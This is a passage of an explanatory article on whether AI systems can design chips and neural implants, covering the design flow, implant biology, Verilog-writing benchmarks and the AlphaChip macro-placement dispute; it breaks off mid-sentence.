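# Could AI systems design their own hardware and the interfaces that connect it to living tissue?

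## What designing a chip and a neural interface involves

Designing hardware means deciding what an electronic device should do and describing it exactly enough for a factory to build it. Until about 1980, people drew chip layouts by hand. Algorithms for arranging components and for turning logic into gates came into use during the 1980s. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) dates the next change to 2018–2023, when machine-learning models began to predict the results of single design steps and tune their settings. Language models that write circuit code and operate design software came next. How much of the work such systems can do is now a practical question, since companies have begun using them on real chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, OpenAI used AI for part of the design of Jalapeño, a processor that went from first design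 to the factory in nine months.

A neural interface is a device that records from nerve cells, stimulates them, or does both. Familiar examples are cochlear implants, which give deaf people a sense of hearing, and deep brain stimulators, which treat movement disorders. These devices need chips too, but their designers also face problems of materials, surgery and biology that designers of ordinary processors do not.

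### From specification to finished chip

A chip begins as a specification, a set of documents, slides and notes that lists what the chip must do, what it connects to, and its targets for power, performance and area (PPA), which designers trade against each other. Experienced engineers usually write it. Xu, Li and Schlichtmann (2026) point out in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* that a small ambiguity in the specification passes into every later step and shows up only as a low-level failure that is hard to trace to its source.

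A one-bit adder, a very small piece of a chip, does one column of ordinary addition in binary. Its specification fits in one sentence: on every tick of the clock, add the one-bit inputs *a* and *b* and the carry from the column to the right, and store the result as a sum bit and a carry bit.

Architects, who are nearly always people, then divide the chip into blocks and decide how data moves between them and what controls that movement. Even a 32-bit adder requires a design choice. The simplest version is a chain of 32 one-bit adders, each of which needs the carry from the one before it, so the result can take up to 65 gate delays. A carry-lookahead adder works out the carries in advance, which is faster but uses more gates. At this stage, many teams also write a software model of the whole system in C, C++ or MATLAB, and engineers later compare the circuit's behaviour with it.

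Design engineers next write the circuit at register-transfer level (RTL). RTL is code, usually in a language called Verilog, that states what each register (a small memory cell) stores on each clock tick. The adder looks like this:

```verilog
module adder (input clk, a, b, cin, output reg sum, cout);
  always @(posedge clk)
    {cout, sum} <= a + b + cin;
endmodule
```

The middle two lines mean that whenever the clock signal rises, the registers *cout* and *sum* take the two-bit result of the addition. Instead of writing Verilog by hand, engineers can let software translate the C or C++ model into RTL, which is called high-level synthesis. The quality of the circuit then depends on the tool and on how well the C code is written.

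Verification means checking, by simulation or mathematical proof, that a design does what its specification requires. The one-bit adder has three data inputs and therefore eight cases, so a simulator can try them all. A 32-bit adder with a carry input, still one of the simplest parts of a chip, has 65 input bits and about 37 billion billion cases. Testing them all at a billion cases a second would take more than a thousand years.

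Engineers therefore simulate only a sample of the possible inputs. They write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones, and they measure coverage, which is how much of the design the tests have exercised. They also write assertions, for example that every request must receive an answer within a fixed number of clock ticks, and use formal tools to try to prove them for all possible inputs. For long workloads, they load the design onto an FPGA, a ready-made chip with reconfigurable logic, which runs it much faster than a software simulator. Engineers can't tell from coverage whether the tests are complete, so they have to judge when to stop testing.

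*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes up 60–70% of the cost and schedule of a chip. It also cites a 2024 industry study in which verification teams peaked at an average of more than 14 engineers, compared with about 12 design engineers. The design engineers also spent about half their time on verification. A fault that verification misses can force the company to correct the design and pay for a second manufacturing run.

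After verification, software does most of the deciding. The programs go by the name of EDA tools (electronic design automation). The first of them, logic synthesis, turns the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of gates and the wires between them. For the adder one possible result is:

```
sum  = (a XOR b) XOR cin
cout = (a AND b) OR (cin AND (a XOR b))
```

An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Both lines contain the term *a XOR b*, and one gate can compute it for both, so the arithmetic takes five gates. Two registers hold the answer. When all three inputs are 1, both outputs are 1, giving binary 11, or three. The synthesis tool picks its gates from the process design kit (PDK), a collection of rules and component models for one manufacturing process. Universities also use academic kits, which imitate a process that no factory runs, so a design made with one cannot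 be manufactured as it stands.

Layout comes next. Floorplanning fixes the chip's outline, the position of large blocks such as memories, and the power lines. Placement gives every gate a position. Clock-tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock signal to the registers, and routing draws the metal wires. Engineers set the constraints, read the reports and decide what to try again.

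Judging later claims about AI requires knowing how much of the work from RTL to layout conventional software can do by itself. OpenROAD, an open-source set of layout tools from a team led by the University of California San Diego, aims to turn RTL into a finished layout within 24 hours, with no human in the loop and no loss of PPA. This is still a goal, and commercial teams continue to spend a great deal of effort on layout. But the OpenROAD tutorial takes a small example processor through the complete flow with a single command. An AI system that gets from RTL to layout by calling such tools has therefore shown less ability than the number of steps completed suggests.

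Before engineers sign off the design, further tools check that signals arrive in time, that the shapes meet the factory's rules, and that the layout still matches the netlist. The result is a layout file, usually in a format called GDSII, that contains the shapes on every layer of the chip. Sending this file to the factory is called tape-out. Once the chips come back, engineers test them for function, speed and power.

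### The parts of an implanted neural interface

*Overcoming failure* (Dalrymple, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a review of how neural implants fail, uses the cochlear implant to show how the parts fit together. An external microphone picks up sound, and a processor converts it into digital commands. A coil on the skin sends the commands and power to a second coil underneath. An implanted pulse generator converts the commands into electric current, which lead wires carry to electrodes in the inner ear. The electric field around the electrodes activates the auditory neurons.

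The electrode is the conductor that touches the tissue. Designers choose its size, shape and material, and whether it pierces the nerve or brain or rests on the surface. Most clinical devices use platinum or a platinum-iridium alloy. According to *Stretchable, Fully Polymeric Electrode Arrays for Peripheral Nerve Stimulation* (2021), companies keep to established metals partly to avoid the risks and regulatory burdens of new materials, although laboratories have built electrodes that perform better. A coating, commonly of iridium oxide, can make the electrode more conductive. Other coatings are meant to reduce inflammation. In *Covalent Binding of Dexamethasone to Polyimide Improves Biocompatibility of Neural Implantable Devices* (2025), researchers attached an anti-inflammatory drug to an insulating plastic.

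The electrode connects to circuits for recording and stimulation. For recording, amplifiers and filters separate the faint nerve signal from the noise. For stimulation, a pulse generator controls the size and timing of the current. Engineers design the digital parts through the same steps as any other chip. The amplifiers, however, are analog circuits, which work with continuous voltages, unlike an adder written in Verilog.

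Power and data often cross the skin between a pair of coils. Adding electrodes increases both the data to transmit and the power needed, and wireless communication already uses the largest share of the power budget. A smaller implanted coil is better for the patient, but it picks up less of the external coil's field, so that field must be stronger.

A sealed package, typically titanium, keeps body fluid away from the electronics, and wires leave it through ceramic or glass insulators. *The rise of bioelectronic medicine* calls the join between the "wet" electrodes and the "dry" electronics a significant challenge, because a long-term implant's packaging must work for at least five to ten years.

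Implants that record nerve signals also need decoding software to turn those signals into something usable, such as cursor movement. Developers fit the software to each person's recordings and refit it as the signals drift. *Bioengineered Interfaces for Peripheral Nerve Sensory Restoration* (2026) recommends machine learning for shortening calibration and compensating for electrical changes at the electrode, but advises against using it as a substitute for a selective and stable implant.

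### Why tissue is a hard place for electronics

Body fluid is warm salt water, which corrodes components and causes short circuits if it gets through the seal. If it gets under an electrode pad, the pad can peel off. Above a certain voltage, the stimulation current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, changes the acidity around the electrode and dissolves metal into the tissue. Designers therefore balance each pulse with an opposite one and keep the voltage within limits, but charge collects at edges and tips, where conditions can be more extreme than the average suggests. Tungsten and stainless steel corrode more readily than platinum-iridium.

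The body also moves, so lead wires that cross a limb or the neck bend thousands of times and eventually break. Every breath and heartbeat shifts soft tissue slightly against a stiff electrode, and this micromotion keeps injuring the tissue for as long as the implant stays in place.

Heat sets a hard limit on what the circuits can do. Dalrymple and colleagues put that limit at 80 milliwatts per square centimetre, above which warming damages tissue. An implant with one square centimetre of surface can therefore use no more than 80 milliwatts, including whatever the coil loses as heat.

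Tissue also reacts to an implant with inflammation and scarring, known as the foreign-body response, even when the materials are biocompatible. In the brain, the response begins when insertion tears small blood vessels, letting in immune cells and iron that the tissue normally keeps out. Within a few days, microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, form a layer 20–35 micrometres thick around the electrode and release substances that harm both neurons and the electrode. Over days to weeks, astrocytes, a type of support cell, enclose the implant in a scar. In nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, white blood cells arrive within hours, and a fibrous capsule eventually grows around the device.

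The scar impedes current, which weakens both stimulation and recording. Recording from single neurons is also harder because a neuron must be within about 130 micrometres of the electrode for its signal to be distinguishable, and the nearest neurons are the ones that die. The scar capsule has some benefits, since it holds the implant still and its electrical resistance usually stabilizes.

It is less certain how much of the trouble with implants the response explains. Dalrymple and colleagues report that researchers have largely blamed it when brain electrodes fail to record from single neurons over the long term. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026), however, cites an examination of 980 microelectrodes implanted in three people for between 956 and 2,130 days. The materials showed damage, but the relation between damage and electrical performance varied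 by electrode type. Signals can also become unstable without any evidence of tissue injury. Many implants, including cochlear implants, still work for years or decades.

This evidence is also slow to gather, which is a problem for human and machine designers alike. A simulator can test the one-bit adder in a fraction of a second and retest it after each correction, but scar tissue takes weeks to form, and the full reaction appears only in a living animal or person.

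### Four degrees of design

"AI designed this chip" can mean very different things, depending on which decisions the system made. The table lists four degrees of AI involvement, from narrowest to widest.

| Degree of design | For a chip | For a neural interface |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning parameters of a human design | Adjusting tool settings, gate sizes or block positions for an existing circuit | Adjusting electrode spacing, or the size and timing of pulses |
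| Implementing a human specification | Writing and verifying the RTL for a processor that people have specified | Working out an electrode array and its circuits to meet stated limits on size, charge and heat |
| Choosing the architecture | Deciding which blocks the chip has and how data moves between them | Deciding whether electrodes go inside a nerve or around it, and what the implant computes on board |
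| Choosing the goals | Deciding what the chip is for and whether to build it | Deciding which condition to treat, or what purpose the connection serves |

The borders are blurry. When an engineer writes a plus sign in Verilog, synthesis software commonly chooses automatically how the adder handles carries, which is a small architectural decision. The distinction is clearer for a whole chip.

The industry's own scales mostly measure how little supervision a system needs. Zang and colleagues count from L0, manual layout, to L4, where AI runs the whole flow from RTL to layout and a human still defines the intent. Cadence, a large vendor of EDA tools, claims "Level 5" autonomy in *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026) for an agent, meaning a language model that runs tools, reads their output and decides its next step in a loop. The agent takes a design from specification through verification,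 and people keep oversight and final signoff. *How AI is Supercharging Chip Design Workflows*, from its competitor Synopsys, describes a Level 5 at which an engineer enters the product specification and the software creates an entire subsystem. Both companies are describing their own products and plans, and even taken at face value, their descriptions start with a human specification or intent. An agent could work for a month without supervision and still only implement what people had asked for.

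"Its own hardware" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean hardware for AI in general, as when a company uses a model to help design the processors on which later models will run. People decide what those processors are for, and the AI system may do anything from tuning to choosing the architecture. It can also mean hardware that a system chooses for itself, which would require the system to set the goals, including what to run on or what living tissue to connect to, and for what purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that many chips are helping to design their successors, but concludes that AI is not close to deciding what those successors should be. A model that writes faultless RTL for an AI processor shows that AI can help design hardware for AI in general, but not whether any system could or would choose hardware for itself.

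## Benchmark tests of language models that write circuit code

A benchmark is a fixed set of automatically marked tasks that researchers use to compare language models. In hardware benchmarks, the model is typically given a human specification and must write the Verilog. A task built on the one-bit adder would supply the one-sentence specification and the names of the inputs and outputs. A simulator then runs the model's circuit on unseen inputs and compares the outputs with those of a correct design, called the golden solution. The model fails the task if any output is wrong.

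A language model can give a different answer each time, so researchers usually collect several samples per task. If *c* out of *n* samples pass, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* samples, drawn at random from the *n*, is correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices in which every sample fails. If 5 of 20 samples are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 15/20, or 0.25. Of the 15,504 ways to choose 5 samples, 3,003 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or about 0.81. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

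A high pass@5 is useful only if someone can tell which of the five answers is right. Extra attempts also tend to help less than this example suggests. *LLM4RTL* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, had a pass@1 of 36% and a pass@5 of 48% on an older benchmark. If the model had a 36% chance on every task, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. The actual pass@5 is much lower because the model evidently solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

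### From textbook exercises to CVDP

*VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) uses 156 exercises from HDLBits, a public website that teaches Verilog. *RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) grades the quality of the design as well as its syntax and function. Scores on VerilogEval rose quickly. In *Revisiting VerilogEval* (Pinckney, Batten and Liu, 2024), GPT-4o passed 63% of the tasks that start from a specification. *VHDLSuite* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 87% on VerilogEval and 55% on RTLLM.

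NVIDIA researchers responded with a harder benchmark, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP) (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025). About 35 engineers, each with more than four years' experience, wrote the problems from scratch. After quality checks, 783 problems remained in 13 categories. The model answers 617 of them in a single response. The other 166 are for agents, which can inspect a small set of files and run tools.

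Nine categories test code writing, and the researchers graded most of that code by running it in a test harness hidden from the model. The other four test comprehension. For these, the researchers measured how closely each response matched a reference answer, or used the model o4-mini as a judge. The code scores are better evidence, because o4-mini got the highest or joint highest marks for answering questions when it was also the judge.

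The best model at release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 33.56% of the single-answer code problems. Its results varied widely by task:

| Task | Problems | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completing partly written RTL | 94 | 34% |
| Writing RTL from a specification | 78 | 48% |
| Modifying existing RTL | 56 | 45% |
| Cleaning up or optimizing RTL | 41 | 44% |
| Fixing bugs | 36 | 53% |
| Writing test inputs | 68 | 25% |
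| Writing assertions | 68 | 19% |
| Writing checkers that judge a circuit's outputs | 53 | 6% |

Models were much worse at verification than at design, and their testbench code often had invalid syntax. They also had difficulty combining existing modules into a new one, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did successfully in 24% of cases.

Newer models score higher. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) measured 58.61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in a single pass. Comparing this with the 2025 figure of 33.56% would exaggerate the progress. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 302 problems, the size of the CVDP subset that runs without commercial software and leaves out the three test-writing categories. On the other five categories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 scores average about 43%. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) makes this mismatched comparison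 between its own 94.7% on the 302 problems and the 33.56%.

### Agents with access to the test results

The highest CVDP scores come from agents that test and revise their code. In *ACE-RTL* (2026), by Deng, Yu and colleagues, one model writes the RTL, a simulator runs it, and a second model diagnoses any failure so the first can try again. The system makes up to 30 attempts in each of five parallel runs. It solved 81% of the completion problems, 96% of those that start from a specification, and 91% of both the modification and debugging problems. Claude 4 Sonnet, working alone, scored 38% to 51% on the same categories. NVIDIA has since claimed that the same kind of agent, running its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, averaged 97.1% over nine CVDP categories.

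But the simulator in ACE-RTL runs the benchmark's own test harness, which CVDP's designers meant to keep hidden, and the agent receives the expected and actual values after each failure. The scores of 81–96% therefore measure how well an agent can repair a circuit when someone already has a correct test for it. In one case, a decoder's specification did not clearly state how to align the data, and the agent worked out the rule by comparing its outputs with the expected ones. Engineers working on a new chip have no such test until the verification team writes it.

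On the agent problems, Yubeaton and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 47.4% without tools and 42.4% with a compiler, a simulator and file commands. The score with tools rose to 47.6% when they rewrote the instructions to make the agent read, plan, edit and check in a fixed order. Adding a synthesis tool and a code checker made almost no difference. In most failed runs, the agent finished normally but submitted an incorrect circuit.

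Scores also depend on settings that many researchers don't report. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) reran seven models after raising the limit per answer from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens (word fragments), and one model rose from fifth place to first. Other conditions also changed between the two runs, so the limit may not explain the whole jump. In July 2026, the industry body Si2 opened a public CVDP leaderboard to make claims easier to compare. The leaderboard marks which results have been independently verified (Berke, 2026, *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard*). Si2's *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0* describes a June update to CVDP that added 100 problems from more than 40 open-source projects, including larger designs and planted bugs.

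### Writing tests and repairing real designs

Correct tests are valuable to agents, and *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents can write them. It gave agents 95 specifications without the circuit code (RTL) and had them build complete testbenches in the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a standard framework for this work. Each testbench had to include a reference model, which is software that predicts the circuit's correct outputs. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier systems for generating UVM code relied on handmade protocol libraries and templates. Agents in DVBench start with an empty submission.

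Qian and colleagues count a task as solved only if the testbench compiles, accepts the correct design and catches all ten faulty versions prepared for that task. The testbench must also reach 90% on each of four coverage measures, and its reference model must make no mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, solved the most tasks, 20 of 95 (21%). Claude Opus 5.5 solved 17%.

These figures understate the quality of the work because the scoring is all-or-nothing. All of the best agent's testbenches compiled, 90 accepted the correct design, and on average they caught 86% of the faulty versions. But they caught all ten faulty versions on only 56% of tasks, and a single missed fault on a real chip can be expensive. Even on the 35 tasks where the agent reached 90% on every coverage measure, its testbenches missed at least one fault in ten cases.

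Qian and colleagues examined 50 failures from an earlier round and blamed 70% of them on insufficient testing. In one task, a network filter had to accept a particular packet type. The agent tried various wrong types, but none that differed from the right one only in the last bit, so its tests would have passed a filter that ignored that bit. DVBench is easier than real verification in one respect, because the agents could run their tests on a correct version of the design as they worked, whereas engineers have to verify a design that may be wrong.

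Agents do better at repairing a bug that someone has already reported. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected 417 real bugs from six open-source hardware projects and gave agents a bug report and all of the project's files. GPT-5.4 fixed 70.7% of the bugs, including 97% of those in CVA6, a processor core, and 64% of those in OpenTitan, a complete security chip with many interacting blocks. Bug-fixing scores depend heavily on the setup, though. In *RTL-BenchLS* (2026), the best model fixed about 12% of bugs, compared with nearly 88% on VerilogEval.

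Rauniyar's *AI Agents for Automatic Chip Design from Specification to GDS*, a small student project at Arizona State University, tested the whole route from specification to layout. It connected a ChatGPT-based agent to OpenROAD's layout tools and tried five designs. Three passed, but a 16-bit multiplier and a signal filter failed because some signals arrived too late for the clock. Five designs are too few to give a success rate, and OpenROAD was partly responsible for the three passes. All of the benchmarks in this section use digital circuits, so they are poor evidence of whether language models can design the analog amplifiers in a neural implant.

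### Typical errors and scarce training data

Verilog looks like software, but software normally runs one line after another, while all the parts of a circuit work at once. Two registers in a row show the difference:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  b <= a;
  c <= b;
end
```

In this code, registers *b* and *c* update at the same moment. Register *c* gets the old value of *b*, so a new value of *a* takes two clock ticks to reach *c*. A programmer might instead read the code as copying *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, which would leave all three equal. With `=` in place of `<=`, the simulator carries out the lines in order and the value reaches *c* one tick early.

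Pinckney and colleagues found that a sorting circuit written by a model mixed the two symbols carelessly. The circuit also updated a counter one tick late on each pass, so sorting *N* numbers took *N* ticks longer than specified. A neighbouring circuit that reads the result at the specified tick will get the wrong answer, whereas a program that runs slightly slowly usually still gives the right one.

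In another example, a model assigned the results of 4-bit logic operations to an 8-bit output without specifying the upper four bits. This makes the NOT result wrong, because Verilog widens the input to eight bits before inverting it, so the upper four bits become ones instead of zeros.

Models were worse at writing testbenches than RTL, even though testbenches read more like ordinary software, so habits carried over from software cannot be the full explanation. A shortage of examples probably matters too. Cui and colleagues cite a count in which standard code collections hold 100 to 1,000 times as many Python files as Verilog files. Companies also keep much of their design knowledge private.

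Deng and colleagues gathered about five million public RTL files but kept only 157,000 after removing duplicates, machine-generated code, files with invalid syntax and other unsuitable material. They used language models to generate 1.7 million training examples from the remaining files. The model trained on these examples scored 65% on CVDP's modification problems, compared with 44% for GPT-5, but it beat the best general model by less than two percentage points in the other three categories.

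With so little public code, test problems may also have leaked into the training data. VerilogEval's exercises come from a public website, and the fixes for HWE-Bench's bugs are in the projects' public histories. Deng and colleagues discarded training files that closely resembled benchmark problems, but a rewritten copy could get past such a filter. NVIDIA tries to limit leakage by withholding CVDP's reference solutions. The best scores on RTL-BenchLS's three new kinds of task, between 12% and 28%, are far below those on VerilogEval. The gap could be due to leakage of VerilogEval's problems or to RTL-BenchLS's tasks being harder.

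### What a pass leaves open

A faulty circuit can pass a benchmark if the test is weak. Bhadra planted small faults in RTLLM's reference solutions and ran the benchmark's own testbenches on them. Of 46 testbenches, 72% caught fewer than 95% of the faults, and three caught none. Two of those three missed an inverted main output. Another reference solution failed its own test, so a correct answer can also fail. Bhadra is an independent researcher working alone, and 14 of the 60 testbenches in Bhadra's own benchmark also caught fewer than 95% of the faults.

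Engineers also learn little about a circuit's speed, size or power use from simulating its RTL, because the simulator normally ignores the delays of individual gates. A slow 32-bit ripple-carry adder passes the same functional test as one with carry-lookahead. To see the difference, engineers must synthesize the circuit and analyse its timing. Bhadra's benchmark includes this step and gives no points to a circuit that misses its clock target.

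Passing a test also doesn't show that the specification was right, because a design that follows a mistaken specification will pass if the test contains the same mistake. Benchmark developers try to remove unclear specifications in advance. For CVDP, engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and the researchers dropped 78 with faulty tests. They dropped about 450 more after a language model rated the problems for ambiguity, consistency and match with the reference solution. On a real project, engineers have to find and resolve such ambiguities.

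## The disputed comparison between AI and conventional tools for chip layout

Google has used a machine-learning system, now called AlphaChip, to lay out parts of its AI processors since 2020. Its developers call the layouts "superhuman", but researchers who tested the public code found that it usually did worse than an optimization method from the 1980s. The dispute has lasted more than five years, and nobody outside Google can examine most of the circuits on which it reports that AlphaChip beat the alternatives. Layout should otherwise be easier to judge than Verilog, because the same software can measure the wires and signal delays of any layout.

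AlphaChip handles one step of layout, called macro placement. A macro is a large ready-made block, often a memory. One section of a chip can contain hundreds of macros among hundreds of thousands of small gates, called standard cells. The positions of the macros determine how much room the cells have and how far signals must travel. Macro placement does not change the circuit itself, so it belongs to the narrowest degree of design, tuning something people have already designed.

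### How AlphaChip places macros

During placement there are no wires to measure yet, so software estimates their length. For each net, which is a group of components that must be connected, it takes the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds the width to the height:

length = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

Suppose macros A, B and C sit at grid positions (1, 1), (5, 4) and (2, 5). One net joins A and B, so its estimated length is (5 − 1) + (4 − 1) = 7. A second net joins all three, so its estimated length is (5 − 1) + (5 − 1) = 8, and the total is 15. If B and C trade places, the first net shrinks to (2 − 1) + (5 − 1) = 5, the second stays at 8, and the total falls to 13. With hundreds of macros, there are far too many arrangements to check every one.

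Google's researchers approached the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to high scores become more likely. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020), in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this works for a chip. The state, meaning what the program knows at each step, consists of the netlist, the macros already placed and the macro to place next. An action puts that macro on one cell of a grid. After the last macro, a conventional program that treats wires as springs positions the standard cells in clusters, and the learning program receives its reward, which is the negative of this cost:

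cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how crowded the layout is, and congestion measures how much of the wiring space the nets would use. A program that minimized wire length alone could pack everything too tightly to leave room for routing the wires. The weights of 0.5 come from later tests of the public code. The program uses this cost as a proxy for the qualities engineers want because measuring real speed and power can take many hours per layout, and the program needs a great many attempts. It also learns slowly from each attempt, a weakness that *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes as low sample efficiency.

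The program reads the netlist with a graph neural network, which represents each component as a list of numbers and updates that list using the lists of the components connected to it. This lets the program take the wiring into account when it chooses a position. The program can also train on earlier circuits before working on a new one, which is called pre-training. In Google's tests, it learned to put macros near the edges and leave an open space in the middle for the standard cells.

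In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers in power, performance and area. Their main results covered five blocks of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI processor, after they had pre-trained the method on 20 other blocks. They also reported that it outperformed two conventional methods, simulated annealing and RePlAce.

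Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and repeatedly changes it at random, for example by swapping two macros as in the toy placement above. It keeps most changes that improve the layout and, early on, some that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck at the first decent arrangement. RePlAce, from the University of California San Diego, treats components as electric charges that push one another apart while the wires pull them together, and it moves all the components at once.

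### The first attempts to check the result

Google kept the TPU circuits private and released the code seven months after publication, with some parts only as compiled programs. A second group at Google ran its own comparison, *Stronger Baselines*, on 20 TPU blocks and 17 older public circuits from IBM, and concluded that a well-built version of simulated annealing beat the new method. A Google committee decided in 2022 that the experiments did not support the group's conclusions, and Google refused to publish the study. Google also fired an engineer involved in the study, who sued for wrongful termination and alleged fraud in the original research. Google's researchers deny any misconduct.

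*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues in San Diego, tested Google's public code after rebuilding its missing parts. The team laid out three open designs, the processors Ariane and BlackParrot and a group of many small processor cores called MemPool, for both a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre manufacturing process. They also ran the IBM circuits. Simulated annealing and a commercial placer from Cadence generally produced better layouts than Google's code. In one comparison, Google's code took 32 hours, annealing took 12.5 hours and Cadence's placer took three minutes.

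The team also found that Google's code used a rough initial placement from commercial software when it grouped the standard cells into clusters, a step the *Nature* paper had not described. Removing the initial placement made the wires up to 10% longer.

Patrick Madden of Binghamton University added the San Diego figures to a comparison of academic tools, which he had maintained for more than 20 years. Averaged over 18 chips, Google's method needed 35% more wire than RePlAce, and annealing needed 17% more, according to Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*. The chips were mostly old contest circuits, and Google's program had not been trained on other circuits first.

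*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) combines the two critical studies with Google's own documents. Some of its objections don't depend on who ran the code properly. The six-hour figure leaves out pre-training time. The cost function contains no timing analysis, yet the *Nature* paper claimed better timing, which varies a great deal from run to run. The *Nature* paper also gives no details about the engineers the program beat or how long they worked on their layouts. Markov also argued that the errors substantially undermined the *Nature* paper's integrity. That accusation needs stronger evidence than poor results on other circuits, since a method can do well on TPU blocks and badly elsewhere without anyone misreporting results.

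Few of the people involved are neutral. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells layout software, and he co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, one of the studies he reviewed. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, supervised Markov's doctorate and, according to Markov, reviewed the *Nature* paper. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that designs chips with AI.

### Google's reply and *Nature*'s review

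Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not run their method. They objected mainly to the lack of pre-training, which they compared to testing AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, without first letting it see a game. They noted that on Ariane, a program without pre-training had needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.

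They also objected that the team had used a twentieth as many collectors (the processes that generate trial placements) and half as many graphics processors (GPUs). On the four circuits with published training curves, the team had stopped training while the program was still improving or after training had gone wrong. The test circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities.

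On pre-training, the critics pointed out that Google had said in its instructions for Ariane that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper, and that Google did not share a pre-trained model at the time. They also noted that Google did not mention training to convergence, the point where further training brings no improvement, in those instructions. These are good reasons not to blame the San Diego team, but they don't show how AlphaChip would have performed if it had been pre-trained and fully trained.

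*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and had it reviewed again. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor wrote to them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". The journal removed the warning in September 2024 and published an addendum by the original researchers. Google released a pre-trained version of the program, known as a checkpoint, and named the method AlphaChip.

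Neither step settled the comparison with other software. The addendum reported a test on one more private TPU block, meant to show that the initial placement did not matter. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, the 2024 version of Markov's critique, objects that Google did not release its pre-training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether the test circuits were also used in pre-training. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results and did not get any. But the checkpoint did make it possible to test Google's most important objection.

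### The retest with Google's trained model

The San Diego team did so in a peer-reviewed study accepted in December 2025. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, changed their experiment in response to each of the main complaints:

| Complaint | 2023 study | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Google's checkpoint, plus the team's own pre-training |
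| Too little computing power | 26 collectors, 8 GPUs | 256 collectors, 8 GPUs (Google used 512 and 16) |
| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds | 400 rounds, with repeated attempts after failures |
| Outdated circuits | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres added |

They also improved the annealing baseline. It used 80 parallel runs, and at nine points the software replaced the other layouts with copies of the best eight. For the main tests, Cadence's tools completed the layout after each method had placed the macros, so the team could compare finished wiring and timing.

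The results for BlackParrot at 7 nanometres were among AlphaChip's worst:

| Method | Wire length | Total timing violation | Time to place macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip with Google's checkpoint | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| RePlAce | 6.7 m | 590 ns | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's placer | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
| Human expert | 6.5 m | 357 ns | Under 12 hours |

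The timing violation adds up how late signals arrive across the circuit, so lower is better. Results were more mixed across all nine combinations of design and process. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven cases and a lower cost in six, but AlphaChip had the smaller timing violation in more than half. Cadence's placer produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all nine cases and a smaller timing violation in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

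The 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot uses an academic process design kit rather than a real factory's, so testing on it only partly addresses the complaint about unrepresentative circuits. The team also tested a version of Ariane that Google had released for a real 7-nanometre process. On that circuit, AlphaChip's wires were 17% longer than annealing's and 26% longer than those from Cadence's placer. The team could not measure timing because Google's file lacked the necessary information. But their AlphaChip run reached a lower cost-function value than Google's published run, 0.761 compared with 0.787, which is good evidence that they were operating it correctly.

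Pre-training did help on large circuits. When the team joined four copies of Google's Ariane into a circuit with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but succeeded with Google's checkpoint. That run took 189 hours, and its wires were still 14% longer than those produced by annealing in 10 hours. On the ordinary versions of Ariane, AlphaChip took about as long to reach a good layout with pre-training as without it, unlike in Google's tests. Training was also unreliable, as one run could succeed while another with the same circuit, machine and settings failed.

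Google was right on one disputed point. The initial placement from commercial software made little difference in the retest, although the team had found a 10% effect in 2023.

Part of the trouble seems to lie in what AlphaChip optimizes. In its best layout of Google's Ariane, the three parts of the cost were:

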